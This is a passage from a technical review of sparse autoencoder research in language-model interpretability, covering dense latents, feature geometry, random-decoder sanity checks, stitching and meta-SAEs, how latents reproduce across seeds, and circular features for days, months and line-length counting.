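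Pairs of latents with opposite directions make sense because a latent's activation can't be negative. Suppose the model represents how far it is through a sentence as a number between −3 and 3 along a direction d. A latent with direction d can contribute 2d to the reconstruction but not −2d, so the SAE needs a second latent with direction −d, even though both latents lie along the same dimension.

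A pair of opposite directions could also represent two different features that rarely occur together. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, such features tended to have opposite directions, because a ReLU can remove negative interference. The directions alone don't show whether a pair represents one signed quantity or two features.

Dense latents could be a by-product of SAE training. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B by removing the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations, then training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense ones still appeared. So the activations contain directions that are in use most of the time, and an SAE that must describe everything with rarely active latents is poorly suited to representing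 them.

They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. The ones they identified include:

- latents that track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text
- latents that fire mainly on nouns, verbs and other words that carry meaning
- latents that affect how confident the model is in its next prediction
- latents that raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a particular letter.

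Layer 25 had 114 letter latents, 21 of them dense, with several for each letter. Some cover short tokens that start with "b", while others cover a longer prefix such as "br". Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting.

Some pairs in the middle layers seem to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair at layer 12 appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such directions and asked a language model which side of the pair the resulting text matched. The language model rated only 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs may track some abstract property that is hard to describe. If they don't, many concepts use the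 same direction in different texts, which is the opposite of one concept spreading over many directions.

Sun and colleagues found no nearly identical pairs among the dense latents, but their score is high only when both the encoders and the decoders match. The latents for "the" and "whose" would score only 0.74 × 0.21, or about 0.16, so this measure would miss sharding. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the redundancy that Zhang and Wang report.

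It is also hard to read the model's own directions off dense latents, because these latents fire together so often that many different sets of directions within the same subspace would reconstruct the activations equally well. Sun and colleagues warn that the SAE may find the right subspace but represent it with different directions from the model's.

### Why related directions bunch together

Real dictionaries have clusters of related latents, whereas the toy models of superposition suggested that features should overlap little. Even when Elhage and colleagues made features correlated, those features usually became perpendicular, though some merged into one. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the clusters in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*: when many features are correlated, overlap between them can help the model.

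They trained a small autoencoder on lists of which words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text, using the 10,000 most common words after removing words such as "the" and "of". The autoencoder gives each word i a vector $w_i$ in a smaller space, adds up the vectors of the words that are present, and reconstructs the list as

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big) ,$$

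where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. The sum in the middle is interference from other words.

Suppose "Christmas" has a vector with a squared length of 0.4, a dot product of 0.2 with each of "December", "winter" and "snow", and a bias of −0.2. If all four words are present, the output for "Christmas" is 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is close to the correct value of 1. If only "December" is present, the output is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The related words supply most of the positive input in the first case, and the bias and the ReLU remove the false activation in the second. Errors remain in other cases. If the other three words appear without "Christmas", the output is 0.4 when it should be 0.

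This arrangement also allows smaller weights. Keeping every word separate requires each vector to have a length of about one, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. An autoencoder that uses correlations to fit the words into 200 dimensions needs a total of only about 200. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours overlap.

The results fit this account. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The autoencoder reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the list, but other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". The vectors for the months formed a circle, as they also do in language models.

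Although each word in this experiment has exactly one vector, the vectors of words that appear in the same passages still cluster, which matches what Li and colleagues found with 256-token blocks. But the autoencoder has one layer and only rebuilds its input, while a language model has to compute with what it stores. Prieto and colleagues accept that their model doesn't capture the full richness of a language model's representations, and they don't have a complete theory of when overlap helps.

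The SAE can itself create clusters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 mixes correlated features into each other's decoder directions, which in a language model's dictionary would raise the cosines between latents that fire in the same texts. Li and colleagues' dictionary had an L0 of 41, which may be too low by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard. Repeating the analysis on dictionaries of the same layer with higher L0 would help to separate clusters created by the SAE from those already present in the model's activations.

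### How well random directions do

These measurements would matter less if the directions in a dictionary were largely arbitrary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this first on synthetic data. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all for the most common features, yet still explained 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common, so the other types' poor results don't show that the task was impossible.

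The main experiment compared SAEs with about 74,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with restricted versions. In one version, the decoder directions stayed frozen at random values while the encoder learned as usual. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In a third, the encoder directions stayed frozen.

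The table gives their results for a Batch TopK SAE with an L0 of 160. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use one latent or five, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone. Its score is the average of success at altering the one fact and success at preserving the others.

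| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, random with the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

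Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. This seems right for single-latent probing, where random decoder directions lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.05, and the gap wasn't statistically significant when those directions matched the covariance of the activations. But a probe uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained in this version. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence about decoder directions in any dictionary.

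Tests that use the decoder directions separate the SAE versions much better than tests that don't. Fully frozen decoders explained 43% to 57% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE. In the editing test, they scored about 0.56, against 0.72 for the trained SAE. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 because it would leave all the other facts intact, so frozen decoders improved on that baseline by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE did. At layer 19 and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the similar scores there are little evidence that frozen decoders work as well as trained ones.

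The soft-frozen version comes closest to the trained one. It matched the trained version on editing, and a language model using written descriptions of its latents could predict when they fire almost as well (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues treat the soft-frozen version's directions as nearly random. They calculate that the chance that any latent could line up with a given feature, with a cosine of at least 0.8, is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

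A latent can point partly towards a feature without lining up with it closely. For example, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can be 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Its cosine with u is 0.6, almost 30 times the typical size for random directions. Even if the cosine with r must be at least 0.95, the cosine with u can reach 0.31. The soft-frozen results therefore show that a dictionary can work fairly well when its latents point only partly towards features, but not that random directions are enough.

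With the limit of 0.8, two latents that both learn u from different random starts would have a cosine of only about 0.36, so a search for near-duplicates with a threshold of 0.7 would miss them. Korznikov and colleagues followed a JumpReLU SAE through training and found that after 5% of the steps it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points. If latents keep much of their random start to the end of training, counts based on cosines will underestimate how many latents share a feature.

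## What changes when the dictionary is retrained or enlarged

If latents follow directions that the model uses, two dictionaries trained separately on the same activations should contain mostly the same latents. Any difference between them comes from the SAE's width, type or seed (the random starting point of training). Researchers can therefore retrain an SAE, match the new latents to the old ones, and see which fail to reappear.

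Retraining can't conclusively show whether a latent reflects the model's own structure. A latent that reappears every time could still be a product of the sparsity penalty, which biases every run in the same way. Absorption, for example, appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested. A latent that doesn't reappear may have been replaced by others that cover the same directions.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

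A wider dictionary can represent things that a narrower one misses, or it can split up what the narrower one already represents. To distinguish these effects, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and moved latents from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025).

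The basic step is to add one latent from the wide dictionary to the narrow one and measure the reconstruction error. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along the French direction. If the narrow dictionary doesn't reconstruct that component, adding a French latent lowers the squared error from 9 to 0. If it already does, adding the latent doubles the reconstructed component to 6 and raises the squared error from 0 to 9.

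In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compare the two smallest dictionaries. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger one, 657 had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or less with every latent in the smaller one. When added to the smaller dictionary one at a time, 628 of these lowered the error, while 598 of the other 879, which had a close match, raised it. One of the 657 fires on "make sure", and the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary, with a cosine of only 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 cut the error by almost 10%, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information that the model holds.

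When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of latents from a narrow dictionary with the similar groups from a wider one, L0, the number of latents active at once, almost always fell. The wider dictionary represented much the same information with fewer active latents, as the sparsity penalty encourages.

The line between the two groups is blurry. Bussmann and Leask chose a cutoff of 0.7 somewhat arbitrarily, based on roughly where most latents change from lowering the error to raising it. In Gemma 2 2B, that change came at about 0.4. In the earlier punctuation example, a comma latent that mixes the shared punctuation vector equally with a part of its own has a cosine of 0.71 with a general punctuation latent, which is just above the cutoff. If its own part were slightly larger, it would count as new, although almost half of its squared length would still lie along the punctuation direction.

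Bussmann and Leask also built a dictionary by adding only the new latents from each successive width and then retraining the decoder. With 40,214 latents, it reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. This suggests that many latents in the widest dictionary divide up information that narrower dictionaries already capture. However, the comparison is uneven because the assembled dictionaries have a much higher L0 (about 110 for one with 10,485 latents, compared with 44 for an ordinary one of similar width), which makes reconstruction easier.

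### Breaking latents into parts

Some latents in the wider dictionaries each closely matched several latents from narrower ones, a pattern that feature composition would produce. To decompose them, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, used about four of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 decoder directions, and explained 55% of the variance in those directions.

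A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

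The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing each part with its closest match from an ordinary SAE of similar width, then retraining the encoder, made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. The wide dictionary therefore seems to reuse many of the directions in the narrow ones. For example, a narrow dictionary might have one latent for scientists, while a wide one has a latent for each of many famous scientists, all with a component along the same "scientist" direction. The "short" latent came to contain the direction for words starting with S in the same way.

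The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained. If every direction were an equal mix of shared parts and a part unique to it, the meta-SAE would leave about half unexplained, so these latents probably have substantial unique parts. Some of what is unique could be real detail, such as whatever distinguishes Einstein from other physicists, and some could be left over from random initialization. The shared parts may not be the model's features either, since the meta-SAE is biased towards sparse descriptions, like any other SAE.

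If the training objective causes composition, a different objective should reduce it. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains an SAE and a small meta-SAE together and penalises the SAE for decoder directions that the meta-SAE can rebuild. The penalty for latent $i$ is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is its decoder direction, $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction, and $\sigma$ sets how close a reconstruction has to be to count. With σ = 1 and directions of length one, the penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0.61 if the squared error is 0.5, and 0.37 if the meta-SAE reconstructs nothing.

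On layer 20 of GPT-2 large, this lowered the average strength of the correlation between two latents' firing by 7.5%. A score for how accurately text descriptions fit the latents rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but squared reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%. One latent for the word "too" split into two, one for the meaning "excessively" and one for "also".

These gains are small, and only 51.6% of latents had a better description score than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. A stronger penalty made the firing correlations worse and raised the error by up to 20%. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing apart directions that share something real. The penalty treats "cat" and "dog" latents, whose directions overlap in the model itself, the same way as a "short" latent that has absorbed the S direction.

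### Training again from a new seed

Changing only the seed is a stricter test because both dictionaries have the same width and training data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

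Only 42% of the latents were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent assigned to it as a match, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, fired on fragments inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss latents that a researcher would want.

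Leask and colleagues had found something very different: 94% of the latents in one GPT-2 dictionary had a match in another of the same width. An earlier draft of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) specifies that these dictionaries had 3,072 latents and came from different seeds. Several differences between the studies could account for the gap:

- **Width.** Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries were roughly 10 to 40 times as wide, and they found that overlap falls as width increases.
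- **Type of SAE.** Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs. When Paulo and Belrose compared types on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones.
- **Matching rule.** Leask and colleagues accepted any latent with a decoder cosine above 0.7, even if several latents had the same match. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing this hardly changed their result. Their extra requirement that the encoders match can only lower the figure, though probably not by much, since encoder and decoder similarity were strongly correlated.

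The SAE's width and type therefore probably matter most. The part of the model it is trained on matters less consistently. In GPT-2 and a small model called SmolLM, SAEs trained on MLP outputs agreed more across seeds than those trained on the residual stream, but in Pythia they didn't.

A cosine threshold can also understate agreement. If latents keep much of their random starting directions, as in the tests with partly frozen decoders, two latents that learn the same thing can have a cosine similarity well below 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases overlap, which fits this explanation.

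Starting dictionaries from the same seed can make them look more alike than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They conclude that the matches Balagansky and colleagues found between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depend on this. Some of the matched latents may be similar because they started with the same weights, which weakens the evidence that the model keeps its directions from layer to layer.

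### How often a latent reappears

Comparing two dictionaries shows whether a latent reappeared once. To estimate how often each latent reappears, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. All had 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. They were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

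Gerasimov and colleagues took one SAE as the anchor and checked, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The reappearance rate of latent $i$ is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for latent } i}{95} .$$

They called a latent stable if its rate was at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the other SAEs) and unstable if its rate was at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The average rate was about 0.75, well above the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in their wider dictionaries. Pairing latents one to one instead gave almost the same matches.

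Stable and unstable latents fire on different kinds of text. The unstable ones fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling. Among latents with reasonably accurate written descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. For example, one unstable latent fires on words containing "cran", while some stable ones fire on reflexive pronouns or on phrases like "no longer". A language model given only the descriptions sorted latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

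One of the stable latents fires on words starting with L, so the division between stable and unstable latents isn't simply one between meaning and spelling. A broad spelling feature like that may be useful in every run, while which word fragments get their own latents depends on the seed. This would fit the first-letter experiments, where a general latent coexisted with many narrow ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group matters by switching latents off. They switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents fire less often (0.18% versus 0.44%). In total, the unstable latents they removed fire 1.6 times as often as the stable ones. Even so, removing unstable latents barely reduced the variance that the SAE explained, while removing stable ones reduced it a lot. When they put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, removing stable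 latents also made its next-token predictions much worse than removing unstable ones did.

Each unstable latent therefore has little effect on its own, but the concepts behind these latents may still be important to the model. A latent for a rare fragment will hardly affect average performance on ordinary text, even if the model depends on that fragment when it occurs.

Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the comparison with other types of SAE at the same width and layer. One of these, Hierarchical TopK, trains a single dictionary to work at several values of L0.

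| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, so the 94% match in Leask and colleagues' much narrower ReLU dictionaries is unsurprising. The ReLU SAEs also explained less variance, so their stability may partly come from leaving out details that other SAEs represent differently each time they are trained. That can't be the whole reason, because the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 and the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 explained almost the same variance, but the TopK SAE had about nine times the share of unstable latents.

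As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. In GPT-2, this share was also lower in deeper layers, and most latents with a match in the next layer were stable.

Some agreement between seeds could come from the SAE's training procedure and the transformer architecture, regardless of what the model has learned. To check, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed, and unstable latents dominated over a wide range of cosine thresholds. The recurring latents in the ordinary GPT-2 therefore depend on what the model learned in training. Latents from the random model could still score highly on how well their written descriptions predicted when they fire, so those scores wouldn't have revealed the difference.

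### Different latents in the same subspace

An unstable latent may disappear because the new dictionary has lost its direction, or because the new dictionary describes the same region with a different set of directions. Four dimensions are enough to show the second case. Suppose one dictionary has latents along the four axes, and another has these four directions:

- (½, ½, ½, ½)
- (½, ½, −½, −½)
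- (½, −½, ½, −½)
- (½, −½, −½, ½)

The second dictionary's latents have length one and are perpendicular to one another, so they span the same four-dimensional space as the first dictionary's latents, which lie along the axes. But every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent reappears with a matching threshold of 0.7.

To look for this in real dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions each group of latents effectively fills, giving less weight to directions along which the group hardly extends. The unstable latents filled 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the stable ones about 80%. The main axes of the unstable latents in one SAE also captured almost as much of the variance of the unstable latents in another SAE as the second group's own axes did.

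This "lower-dimensional" subspace still has about 450 dimensions, or 59% of 768. Part of the gap may also come from group size, because there are about 1,600 unstable latents and 8,600 stable ones, and a smaller set of directions fills a space less evenly. Some agreement between seeds is also expected by chance, since a random 460-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's residual stream would capture about 60% of the variance in another.

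A second test leaves less room for other explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish one SAE's unstable latents from its other latents by their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds. That wouldn't happen if unstable latents pointed in arbitrary directions, so they seem to come from a particular, though large, region of the residual stream.

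They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 100 known feature directions in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane, with eight features active at a time. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane. Each of the 20 was a separate feature with a fixed direction, so a latent can be unstable even when there is a definite feature to find.

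Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent. Others may fit noise, as in the two-cloud example, and curved concept manifolds could also allow many equally good sets of latents. Each explanation undermines the hope of a unique list of features, but they have different implications for the model. In the artificial data, each feature has one direction that the SAE can't find, whereas a concept on a manifold may have no single direction.

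Gerasimov and colleagues nevertheless built a dictionary from reproducible latents that explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. They pooled the latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, filled a dictionary of the usual width with the ones that reappeared most often, and trained it further on about two million tokens. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents did much worse, and even an SAE trained from random weights on the same number of tokens outperformed it. During the further training, however, some latents in the first dictionary moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that such directions also help with reconstruction.

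### What makes two latents the same

These percentages depend on what counts as a match. Latents can share a direction without ever firing together, or fire together without sharing a direction, so Suvorikova and colleagues argue that anyone who calls two latents the same feature has to specify what they are comparing.

The criteria often agree when similarity is high. Leask and colleagues compared their dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that, for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine predicted the similarity of the latents' activations well. These were narrow ReLU dictionaries, though. In wider ones, Zhang and Wang found many near-duplicate directions with quite different encoders.

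Suvorikova and colleagues propose a comparison that allows one latent to correspond to several in the other dictionary. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total squared activation. Optimal transport then redistributes the weights of one dictionary to match those of the other, minimizing the total weight moved, with each move multiplied by the difference between the two latents. In the main version, that difference is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the co-activation score.

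The ten French latents show how much the choice of transport cost matters. A general French latent in one dictionary would send a tenth of its weight to each of the ten in the other, so the plan correctly links it to all of them. But each has a co-activation score of only 0.32 with the general latent, which makes the cost 1.37 out of a maximum of 2. The cost would be zero if it were computed from decoder directions. The two dictionaries would therefore match perfectly on the direction they write but poorly on their units.

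A real match can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In two SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of latents, one in each SAE, that both fire mostly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, almost 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. The second latent apparently also represents some of what other latents represent in the first dictionary.

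They then compared SAEs from different seeds on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger story model, with widths of 3,072 and 6,144. The strongest latents, which made up about half of the total squared activation, accounted for 16% to 29% of the mismatch between seeds. The weakest, which made up about a tenth, accounted for 28% to 40%. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that latents that change with the seed tend to contribute little, although they compared latents by direction and this comparison used firing.

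Researchers often compare latents by the text on which they fire most strongly, but that text often changes when an SAE is retrained with different settings. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six SAEs on each of two Gemma models from the same starting weights, changing one training choice at a time, such as the learning rate or the L0. The shared starting weights let Noël compare each latent across the six SAEs. A latent fired most strongly on the same token in two SAEs only 13.9% of the time in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. For Gemma-2-2B, picking at random from the tokens where the latent fires would give 3.5%.

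A typical latent fired on about a hundred tokens in the test text, so small changes in its activations could change which token was strongest. Agreement on the strongest token fell further with more text, because there were more candidates. This matters for ablation tests, because researchers usually remove a latent at its strongest token and measure how much the model's output changes. In Noël's experiments, 7.6% of the variation in these effects in Gemma-2-2B, and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B, looked like disagreement between dictionaries about particular latents. When Noël measured every dictionary at the same tokens, these figures fell to about zero and 2.4%.

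Latents that seem to have different effects in two dictionaries may just have been tested in different places. The result covers only latents that fired in all six SAEs on some of the same tokens, which makes agreement more likely. The effects would probably differ more between SAEs trained from different seeds.

### Sets of active latents

If individual latents are unreliable, a researcher might identify a concept by the whole set of latents that fire on it. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether such a set stays the same within one dictionary. They compared the latents that fire on a noun in a sentence like "This is a shovel" with those that fire on the same noun when an adjective precedes it, as in "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the original latents to keep firing and a few new ones to start.

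Instead, 20% to 60% of the noun's latents typically switched off. The share grew as Bolik and colleagues added more adjectives, up to five, and it often grew with depth. They found broadly the same pattern in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In constructed data, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly did keep the old latents when a second feature appeared, so the loss isn't an inevitable result of using an SAE. (It is unavoidable in a TopK SAE, where every new latent has to displace an old one.)

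Absorption, in which a "yellow shovel" latent takes over from the general one, does not seem to explain the loss, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way. Many of the lost latents had been active at earlier layers, up to about 60% of them in the middle of the model. Bolik and colleagues checked the encoder's values for these latents on the noun, before the cut-off that decides which latents fire. About 80% were close to zero and few were strongly negative, so the adjective had mostly left the latents too weak to fire, without pushing the activation in the opposite direction.

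Some of this change must come from the model, because attention adds information from the adjective to the noun's activation. The percentages also give equal weight to a latent that barely fires and one that supplies most of the reconstruction. The direction for "shovel" could therefore stay nearly constant while many of the active latents change, but a researcher who used the list of active latents to recognise the concept would still miss it in some sentences.

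## Concepts that occupy more than one dimension

In most of the cases so far, the model could have stored a concept along one direction, and the SAE split it into several features. Some concepts need more than one dimension. The days of the week form a cycle, so if they lay in order along a straight line, two neighbouring days, such as Sunday and Monday, would sit at opposite ends. Arranging them in a circle keeps all neighbouring days close together, but requires two dimensions.

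### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift can separate it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could fail the first requirement, because they may just be two independent one-dimensional features. Dog breeds, with a separate direction for each breed, fail the second.

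To find multi-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. When they ranked 1,000 groups by how well they met a relaxed version of the condition for such features, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th respectively. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

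### How many latents a circle needs

Suppose the activation for a day is the point (cos θ, sin θ). Two coordinates describe the circle exactly if they can be negative, but a latent's activation can't be negative. Two latents can therefore only represent points in the wedge between their directions, which covers less than half the circle.

Three latents are enough if they point at 0°, 120° and 240°. A point at angle φ between the first two needs the activations

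$$f_1 = \frac{\sin(120^\circ-\varphi)}{\sin 120^\circ}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin 120^\circ} ,$$

which are both 1 at φ = 60°. (The SAE's bias could shift the circle to where two latents can reach it, but then both would have to fire on every token that has nothing to do with days, just to cancel the shift.)

| Description of the circle | Number of units | Active at once | Largest error, as a share of the radius |
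|---|---|---|---|
| Signed coordinates | 2 | up to 2 | 0 |
| Non-negative latents, 120° apart | 3 | up to 2 | 0 |
| One latent per day | 7 | 1 | 0 on the days, 43% midway between them |
| Narrow detectors | 32 | 1 | 10% |

If only the seven days occur, representing a day takes about 1.9 active latents on average with the three latents, but only one if each day has its own latent. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven latents over three when the dictionary has room. Engels and colleagues make the same argument for why an SAE will use many latents to represent a two-dimensional feature.

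### What the model does with the circle

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. The researchers then changed the day or month token's position on the circle to that of another day or month, and replaced the rest of the token's activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month.

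Grouping latents in Mistral produced a plane that worked nearly as well as one fitted with labels and transferred better between layers. When used two layers earlier, it still worked, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

The plane therefore carries enough information to identify the day. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into plain addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), in over 60% of cases. The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but at the answer position the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for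 the resulting month until layers 22 to 25.

The model uses more than one dimension for arithmetic. It represents the sum with several circles, such as ones that repeat every 5 or 10 numbers, and changing the position on these circles changed its answers. A single set of 28 neurons does this addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

The day and month circles might not be single features. In Prieto and colleagues' word-list autoencoder, the months formed a circle even though every word had its own vector. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) argues more generally that one-dimensional concepts can produce curved shapes if their strengths are heavily correlated. The day circle could therefore be seven one-dimensional features whose directions happen to lie near a plane.

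### Counting characters along a curve

A stronger case for a multi-dimensional feature comes from a concept with many more values, the number of characters already in the current line. In text with a fixed line width, a model needs this count to predict the next line break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

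When residual stream activations are averaged for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe could still predict the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, much as you can tell how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase from their height alone.

In a crosscoder with 10 million latents, they found ten that divide this curve into overlapping segments. One fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the segments get wider as the count rises. Two or three are active at a time. Together, the ten reconstruct the curve well, though the reconstruction has slight kinks at the latents' directions. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar hill-shaped responses in SAEs for open models, and adds that automatic descriptions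 of the latents often miss their role in counting.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that removing the six-dimensional subspace harmed predictions of line breaks much more than other predictions. When they replaced the model's position in the subspace with the average position for another count, the model changed where it broke the line.

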